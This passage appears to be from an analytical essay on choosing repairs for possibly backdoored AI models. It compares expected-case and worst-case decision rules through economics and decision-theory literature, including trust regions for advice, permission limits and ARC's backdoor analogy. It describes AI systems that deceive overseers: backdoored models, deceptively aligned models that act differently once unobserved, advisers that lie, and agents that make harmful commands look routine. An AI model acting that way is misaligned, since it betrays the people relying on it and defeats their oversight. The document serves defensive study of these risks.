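The rule uses only the two extremes. If broad unlearning lost 39 points against a simple trigger instead of 12, its score wouldn't change, although its expected loss under the original prior would rise from 13.4 to 18.8. The rule also doesn't specify the weight η. Two economic models from 2026 apply the rule to an AI that may be misaligned, meaning it may act against its user's interests, and the weight has a different meaning in each.

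### Limiting what a suspicious AI can do

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who must decide whether to let an AI choose which patients to treat. The designer's payoff is 1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The designer knows what share of each group of patients would benefit. The AI may try to maximise the designer's payoff or to minimise it. In the worst case, the AI tries to minimise it and the information given to the AI is as useful as possible for doing harm. The designer's attitude to risk determines the weight η on the worst case, so η is not the probability that the AI is misaligned.

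The designer has two safeguards. The first fixes the share of patients in each group who receive treatment but lets the AI choose which patients. The second limits how much the AI's information can reveal about who would benefit.

In one example, 4/9 of patients would benefit from treatment. If the designer fixes the treatment rate at 4/9 and gives the AI unlimited information, an aligned AI treats exactly the right patients, for a payoff of 4/9. A misaligned AI treats only patients who wouldn't benefit, for a payoff of −4/9. With a weight of η = 5/8 on the misaligned case, the weighted payoff is −1/9, so the designer would do better to treat no one. Without the fixed rate, the worst case would be −5/9, because a misaligned AI could treat everyone who wouldn't benefit.

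Fudenberg and Liang prove that this symmetry is general. When information is unlimited, the best achievable pairs of worst-case and best-case payoffs form a line with a slope of −1. Changing the treatment rate moves the designer along this line, so raising the best-case payoff by one unit lowers the worst-case payoff by one unit. A designer with η above 1/2 should therefore not use the AI.

Limiting the AI's information improves the trade-off between best-case gain and worst-case loss. Suppose the designer limits it so that, given what the AI knows, every patient still has at least a 1/3 chance of benefiting, and lowers the treatment rate to 1/6. An aligned AI can still find patients who are certain to benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. The worst a misaligned AI can do is treat patients with a 1/3 chance, for a payoff of −1/18. The best-case gain is now three times the worst-case loss, and the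 weighted payoff is 1/36, the highest possible for η = 5/8.

The best limits are lopsided. If most patients in a group wouldn't benefit, the designer should let the AI learn who clearly would, but may need to stop it from learning who clearly wouldn't. If most would benefit, the opposite applies. The designer should also stop relying on the AI first in groups where the right default is most obvious. Their formulas give these cut-offs for an example with three age groups:

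| Age group | Share who would benefit | Weight on the worst case at which the designer stops relying on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

A defender could use similar limits on a suspicious model instead of repairing it, or after a light patch. Halving an agent's daily command limit is like lowering the treatment rate, since it reduces both useful work and possible damage. Stripping file paths and other likely triggers from its inputs might reduce risk with less loss of useful work, because a clean model may hardly need them. This is only an analogy, because the theoretical model covers a single decision by an AI that is either wholly aligned or wholly misaligned, while a backdoored model is helpful until the trigger appears.

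### Discounting extreme advice

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, treat the weight as a probability. A decision maker receives advice from an AI that reports its beliefs truthfully with a known probability α. Otherwise it may say anything, and the decision maker assumes the most damaging message. The aim is to maximise

α × (expected payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (worst expected payoff if it isn't)

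Any optimal strategy is provably equivalent to one with a "trust region". The decision maker takes reports inside the region at face value and treats a report outside it as if the AI had reported a less extreme belief on the region's edge. A misaligned adviser does the most damage with extreme claims, so limiting how far any claim can move the decision removes much of the danger.

If the question has only two possible answers, the decision maker should ignore the adviser whenever α is 1/2 or less, because a misaligned adviser can give the wrong answer just often enough to cancel out the truthful reports. With more possible answers, a misaligned adviser has to lie more often to do this. If there are ten equally likely answers and the adviser knows the right one, its advice is useful whenever α is above 1/10, provided that better information would improve the decision.

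To see how much useful advice a trust region wastes, suppose the AI estimates the probability that a statement is true, its honest estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the decision maker wants to minimise squared error. Solving Dworczak and Smolin's equations for this case gives:

| Probability that the AI is truthful | Estimates taken at face value | Value of the advice lost if it is truthful | Extra damage avoided if it isn't |
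|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% | 37% | 82% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 11% | 60% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 0.4% | 23% |

The last column compares the trust region with believing everything, counting only damage beyond what the decision maker would suffer with no advice. As in the knapsack problem, the first bit of caution sacrifices very little of the advice's value. With a 99% chance that the AI is truthful, the decision maker gives up less than half a percent of that value and avoids almost a quarter of the extra damage.

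The trade-off is gradual only if the decision can be adjusted by degrees. If the decision maker can only accept or reject something and has no information of their own, the best policy is generally to trust the adviser completely or ignore it. A defender deciding whether to keep or replace a model faces a similar either-or choice.

This way of weighting the cases also suits a defender in the running example who trusts only part of the prior. Suppose they are confident that 30% of such models have a backdoor, but unsure that only a third of those backdoors are hidden. They can put a weight of 0.7 on a clean model and 0.3 on the worst attack. The patch then scores 20, broad unlearning 19 and replacement 30, so broad unlearning narrowly beats the patch, which the full prior favoured. Because the defender is unsure about the type of attack, they give up 10 points on a clean model instead of 2,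 which is still far less than the 30 points that a worst-case defender gives up.

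## When is it right to plan for the worst case?

From the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, most decision theorists thought that a rational person facing unknown probabilities should plan for the worst case, as the economist Harsanyi (1975) recalls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*. Most then switched to expected value. AI safety researchers are now having a similar argument, because some of the failures they worry about would be irreversible.

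### Savage's axioms and Harsanyi's objection

The main argument for expected value comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage started from axioms about how a reasonable person ranks options, and showed that anyone who follows them acts as if they assigned a probability to every possibility and chose the option with the best average result.

The most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same outcome in some situation, that outcome shouldn't affect which option a person prefers. The worst-case objective breaks this rule. In the running example, the light patch and broad unlearning both lose 12 points against a simple trigger, and a worst-case defender prefers broad unlearning because its largest loss is 40 instead of 62. If only that shared loss changed, from 12 to 70, the largest loss would be 70 for both repairs and the defender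 would be indifferent, even though the repairs would still differ in the other two columns.

Harsanyi objects to the worst-case rule with an example that doesn't rely on axioms. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. The worst-case rule (called maximin when people measure gains instead of losses) requires you to take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the other job. The same reasoning would stop you from ever crossing a street, because a car might hit you.

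The same thing happens in the running example. If the probability of a hidden trigger fell from 10% to one in a million, the patch would have an expected loss of about 4, but a worst-case defender would still replace the model and lose 30.

Harsanyi concedes that the worst-case rule sometimes gives sensible answers, but only when its choice also has an expected value at or near the best available. Under the original prior, replacement fails this test because its expected loss is 30, while the patch's is 10. It would pass if the trusted model lost 10 points or fewer. A defender with a trusted model that good therefore doesn't need to decide which objective is right.

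Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who judged societies by how well their worst-off members do. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had already called this standard of fairness and the rule for choices under uncertainty "two very different things". That distinction may protect Rawls's view of justice from Harsanyi's criticism, but it doesn't help a defender who plans for the worst case, because the defender is choosing under uncertainty.

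### Betting on unknown odds

The best-known challenge to Savage is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In the version in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), an urn contains 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather win $10 if a ball drawn from the urn is black than if it is red, but would also rather win $10 if it is red or yellow than if it is black or yellow. Both times, they choose the bet whose odds they know. No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the opposite.

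Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow this. Suppose someone considers every probability of red from zero to two thirds and judges each bet by its lowest expected value. The bet on black is then worth $3.33 and the bet on red is worth nothing. The bet on red or yellow is worth $6.67, and the bet on black or yellow is worth $3.33.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that people who choose this way behave strangely when they learn something new. To adapt one of their examples to repair, suppose a third of the backdoors from some source use rare phrases as triggers, and the rest use file paths or dates in an unknown ratio. The defender can train away either phrases and dates or file paths and dates. A cautious defender chooses file paths and dates, which together make up two thirds of the backdoors whatever the ratio.

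Then a bug report rules out dates. Removing phrases now works with a probability of at least one third, but removing file paths might not work at all. The defender therefore switches to removing phrases and dates, which was the worse choice before the report. A defender who foresaw this switch might prefer not to read the report, even though reading it takes no time or effort.

The defender could avoid this by sticking to the original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that past spending then affects later choices. Suppose someone can buy a ticket that pays $10 if the ball is yellow. They then learn that it isn't yellow and can bet on black or red. Someone who sticks to the plan that looked best at the start will bet on red if they bought the ticket and on black if they didn't, although the ticket is now worthless.

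Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these are reasonable trade-offs. A theory can fully have any two of three properties, but not all three: it allows every attitude to unknown odds, it makes people carry out their original plans, and it makes choices depend only on what may still happen. The defender who refuses to read the bug report would read it if they could commit to the original repair first, so they aren't avoiding information as such. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* describes updating rules that keep people to their plans, but by Siniscalchi's argument, such rules generally have to let possibilities that didn't happen affect later choices.

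The problem doesn't arise in the running example. Suppose a defender thinks the probability of a hidden trigger is between 10% and 40%, with the probability of a simple trigger fixed at 20%. Every repair loses at least as much against a hidden trigger as on a clean model, so 40% is the worst probability for every plan. The defender therefore acts like a Bayesian who puts the probability at 40%, both before and after running a detector. The problem arises only when different repairs have different worst cases, as with the file paths and phrases.

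Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation for Ellsberg's choices that matters more for repair. In real life, someone who offers a bet at unknown odds may have rigged them, so avoiding such bets is a good habit, but people wrongly apply it to an urn that nobody has rigged. On this account, caution is rational when an opponent can manipulate the odds, so even these critics would accept some caution about a model from an attacker who could foresee the repair.

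### Failures that no one can undo

Paul Christiano, one of the theorists behind the trigger game, argues that good average performance isn't enough when a powerful AI system could quickly do irreversible damage.

Average performance can be enough in other settings. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that developers have time to see mistakes and retrain the model. The goal is then for the total shortfall, compared with a model that always behaves as intended, to be at most of the order of

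ρk√T

Here ρ is the most that one decision can matter, k is the number of decisions the model makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. If T grows a hundredfold, the total shortfall grows only tenfold, so the average per decision falls by 90%. The bound is useful only if ρk, roughly the damage the model can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Standard proofs of such a bound cover only convex losses, though Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly.

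Christiano also warns that many small harms can add up if people can't understand what an AI system is doing. This could happen if a backdoor makes a model write subtly insecure code.

The stakes also depend on the safeguards around the model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats a company's internal use of a slightly superhuman system for AI research as low-stakes, assuming the company's security is good enough. So a company may be able to lower the stakes by improving its security, without changing the model's weights.

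For higher stakes, Christiano suggests three approaches: adversarial training, verification (proving that no input causes bad behaviour) and transparency (understanding the model's internal reasoning). Letting the adversary alter the model's internal activity as well as its inputs can make adversarial training easier, and BEEAR and latent adversarial training later did this for backdoors. Critics object that the adversary has to find every kind of failure, because a single missed one can cause a catastrophe, and that nobody can write down exactly what a verifier should check.

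Christiano is most hopeful about transparency for models that competently pursue the wrong goal. Gradient descent can make a part of a model competent only if training exercises that part, so researchers may find the problem by watching the model process its training data. But a poisoned model's training data include the attacker's examples, so a defender who has only clean data might never see the relevant part active.

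The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for an objective between average-case and worst-case performance. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

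This would give an expected-case defender a number instead of a guess. But an attacker could plant a trigger that activates all 20 features together, and the true probability would then be at least as high as the probability that the trigger appears. The method also needs a reliable test for catastrophic outputs, which ARC doesn't yet know how to build. In experiments so far, its estimates have been no more accurate than those from importance sampling, a standard technique that samples rare cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

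### Worst-case thinking as a research method

*My research methodology* instead uses the worst case to develop training methods. Christiano proposes a method, looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction, and then changes the method to rule that story out. He wants a method for which nobody can think of such a story, and puts the chance of finding one at 25–50%. He argues that thinking of one failure is often quicker than working out how a method usually behaves.

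In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked why the comparison with cryptography hadn't made Christiano more pessimistic, as it had Dai. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and that people often fail to act on such warnings because security is a low priority.

Another commenter argued that people can always come up with a failure story, because designers can never consider every situation and the model might do something terrible in one they missed. Christiano answered that a story has to remain plausible as people add detail, including what the model learned and why that leads to harm, but agreed that deciding when to stop takes judgement. A third commenter preferred to add assumptions about the AI's surroundings and reduce the remaining risk to a low level, even if some unlikely failures remain possible.

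The last suggestion is closest to what a defender needs, because a defender has to choose a repair now and can't keep rejecting methods for years as a researcher can. Christiano's demand for detail could still help the defender decide which attacks belong in the uncertainty set. The defender could include an attack only if someone can explain how the attacker would plant it, why it would survive the repair and how it would cause harm. That would stop the set from growing every time someone imagines a vague new threat.

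### Reasons for assuming the worst

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for assuming that things will go as badly as possible. People often conflate these reasons, but they have different implications for someone repairing a model.

| Reason | Example from AI safety | What it means for a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is optimising against you | A misaligned AI looks for harmful plans that its human reviewers will miss | Plan for the worst attack that this opponent can make |
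| Most of the possibilities are bad | Most models that do well in training might be misaligned | Give backdoors a higher probability |
| You want a general solution | Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message | Useful for researchers who design repairs for many people |
| Your work matters most in bad scenarios | Researchers who think disaster is unlikely study worse scenarios than they expect | Useful for choosing research, not a repair |
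| Many unlikely failures add up | A terrorist joins the team that labels training data | Count all the unlikely attacks |
| People are too optimistic when they plan | People in general underestimate what will go wrong | Raise the estimates of harm |

Only the presence of an opponent gives a defender a direct reason to minimise the largest loss. Bad possibilities, unlikely failures and optimism are reasons to make better estimates, which a defender can use while still minimising expected loss. For example, if 100 independent attacks each have a 0.1% probability, the chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%. Ignoring them all would be a serious mistake in the defender's prior, and correcting it would not require a worst-case objective.

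Shlegeris admits that he failed to distinguish an opponent from a process that merely happens to produce bad results. The distinction matters when repairing a model. A defender can mostly ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance that fine-tuning accidentally strengthens a backdoor, because nobody chooses which run occurs. But if one trigger in a thousand survives fine-tuning, an attacker who tests triggers in advance can use that one every time. A defender should therefore average over the chance outcomes of training but plan for the worst trigger that a capable attacker could find.

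Critics of Shlegeris's list point out that worst-case assumptions make many machine learning problems impossible, and that even the best worst-case solution may be unacceptable. One suggested that low worst-case regret is a more sensible goal than good worst-case predictions, which supports minimax regret over the ordinary worst-case objective.

### Models that behave well only when tested

Some researchers study backdoors partly because they worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. As Hilton (2024) explains in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, the model might look for signs that it is in training and "take the mask off" once it sees none. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* matches the two problems as follows:

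| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model |
|---|---|
| The original model | A model that behaves well everywhere |
| The model with a backdoor | A model that behaves well only in training |
| The trigger | A sign that training is over |

The analogy holds well for behaviour, because in both cases the bad model closely resembles the good one on ordinary inputs and differs on rare inputs that testers may never try.

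An attacker plants a backdoor, while deceptive alignment would come from ordinary training. Treating training as an attacker is a worst-case assumption, and ARC acknowledges that this is difficult because an attacker with no limits always wins, while any particular limit may be unrealistic. Training isn't designed to defeat the defender, so the main concern is how often it produces a deceptive model, and an expected-case calculation makes sense if anyone can estimate that frequency. Once such a model exists, though, it may work against its overseers, so they have the same reason for caution as someone facing a human attacker.

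Another difference is that the trigger in ARC's game is random, while a deceptive model would work out for itself when to misbehave. This weakens the voting defence, which trains new models on the suspect model's answers. ARC suspects that training from scratch might recreate the original problem, and that methods favouring simpler or more general models might also favour deception.

ARC's most hopeful suggestion is to watch the whole training process. A defender who saw the secret key could detect an otherwise undetectable backdoor. Similarly, developers who can inspect a model's training data and intermediate versions may notice when bad behaviour appears. Developers who suspect their own pretraining data can do this, but people who have downloaded a stranger's checkpoint usually can't, so they have reason to be more cautious.

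### A customer-service model and an agent with critical access

Suppose two companies download the same suspicious model. One uses it to answer questions about orders. Staff can reverse a mistaken refund, and good logs let them find mistakes and retrain the model every day. The other company uses it as an agent that runs commands on systems controlling a power supply, where one command could do permanent damage.

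We can represent these cases with the running example's losses and prior, changing only the harm weight, λ. With λ = 0.2 for customer service, the patch has the smallest expected loss (3.6) and the smallest worst-case loss (14). With λ = 10 for the agent, replacement has the smallest expected and worst-case losses (both 30), while broad unlearning has an expected loss of 44 and a worst-case loss of 310. Each company would therefore choose the same repair under either objective.

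The table shows how the best choice changes as we vary one fact at a time. "Stop" means using no model, which we assume loses 60 points. When we vary the probability of a hidden trigger, we adjust the probability of no attack so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

| Change | Customer service, expected case | Customer service, worst case | Agent, expected case | Agent, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
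| None | Patch | Patch | Replace | Replace |
| Harm weight becomes 1 | Patch | Replace | Patch | Replace |
| Good evidence that a hidden trigger has a 2% probability | Patch | Patch | Broad unlearning | Replace |
| Attackers adapt, raising that probability to 40% | Patch | Patch | Replace | Replace |
| No trusted substitute | Patch | Patch | Broad unlearning | Stop |
| A substitute that loses only 10 points | Patch | Replace | Replace | Replace |

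The customer-service company should pay most attention to whether its errors really are reversible. If the model has access to customers' addresses and payment details, a backdoor could leak them, and no one can reverse a leak. The harm weight might then rise to 1 or more, and the company would have to decide how much it trusts its prior. An attacker can also pose as a customer and put poisoned conversations into the logs the company uses for retraining.

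As long as λ stays at 0.2, better evidence about attacks would not change the choice among these three repairs, because the patch beats both alternatives even if a hidden trigger is certain. The patch also remains the best choice if attackers adapt, provided that they don't find a way to do more harm than the table shows.

For the agent, if the probability of a simple trigger stays at 20%, broad unlearning has a lower expected loss than replacement only when the probability of a hidden trigger is below about 5%. To be 95% confident that it is, the company would need to test about 59 independent models from the same source and find no hidden triggers. That calculation assumes a perfect test, which nobody has.

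A higher harm weight makes the problem worse. Suppose λ is 1,000 and hidden triggers are the only threat. An expected-case defender should prefer replacement to the patch if the probability of a trigger is above about 0.05%. Ruling out a probability that high would take about 6,400 clean models and the same perfect test. A version of Harsanyi's complaint then applies to the expected-case defender too, because a remote possibility determines the choice. But unlike a worst-case defender, an expected-case defender would still choose the patch if the probability were low enough.

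If a company could justify keeping a model that controls critical systems only when the probability that a trigger exists is tiny, and no available evidence could establish a probability that small, the company may as well act as though the trigger exists. This seems the best argument for planning for the worst case with such models, and it doesn't require rejecting Savage's axioms.

That argument is weaker when there is no trusted substitute, because shutting the agent down also does harm, perhaps to people who rely on the power supply. A worst-case defender who compares only attacks can easily miss this harm, so the loss table should include it.

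### Capping the worst case and restricting permissions

A defender can also combine the objectives by minimising expected loss subject to a cap, K, on the worst-case loss:

min over θ of the sum over a of π(a) L(θ, a), subject to max over a of L(θ, a) ≤ K

In the original example with λ = 1, a cap of 62 or more allows the patch. A cap from 40 up to 62 leads to broad unlearning, a cap from 30 up to 40 leads to replacement, and no repair meets a lower cap. With a cap of 50, the expected loss rises from 10.0 to 13.4, a modest increase for avoiding a possible loss of 62. Lowering the cap to 35 raises the expected loss to 30.

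This rule, which caps the possible loss, suits an organisation that can survive losses up to some level but not beyond it. Remote possibilities don't affect the choice as long as their losses stay under the cap. If a loss could exceed the cap, Harsanyi's objection applies again, because a one-in-a-million attack can rule out an otherwise excellent repair.

The defender could instead limit the probability of a large loss, for instance by requiring no more than a 5% chance of losing over 50 points. This rule would reject the patch under the original prior but allow it under a prior with a 3% chance of a hidden trigger. The rule avoids Harsanyi's objection, but it again depends on the prior, and it treats a loss of 51 points the same as a loss of 5,000.

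Defenders can also repair the model for the likely attacks and restrict what it can do. Suppose tighter permissions reduce useful performance by 4 points and prevent 80% of the remaining harm. With λ = 1, the combined loss from the patch and the restrictions is 6 points on a clean model, 8 against a simple trigger and 18 against a hidden one. The expected loss is 7.6 and the worst-case loss is 18. Both are lower than with any of the three repairs alone, so defenders can agree on this plan even if they disagree about the objective.

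With λ = 10, the restrictions help, but broad unlearning with restrictions still has a worst-case loss of 74. Its expected loss is 20.8, which is better than replacement's 30. The patch with restrictions would beat replacement in the worst case only if the restrictions prevented more than 96% of the harm. Blocking every irreversible command might achieve that, but could also remove most of the agent's usefulness.

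Ordinary software outside the model can enforce permissions, so a trigger can't simply switch them off, and the defender can test them without knowing the trigger. But a backdoor can do harm through whatever the permissions allow. For example, an agent allowed to write code but not run it can still write insecure code for someone else to run. Asking a person to approve each dangerous command helps only if that person can recognise a bad one, and a capable attacker will try to make bad commands look routine.
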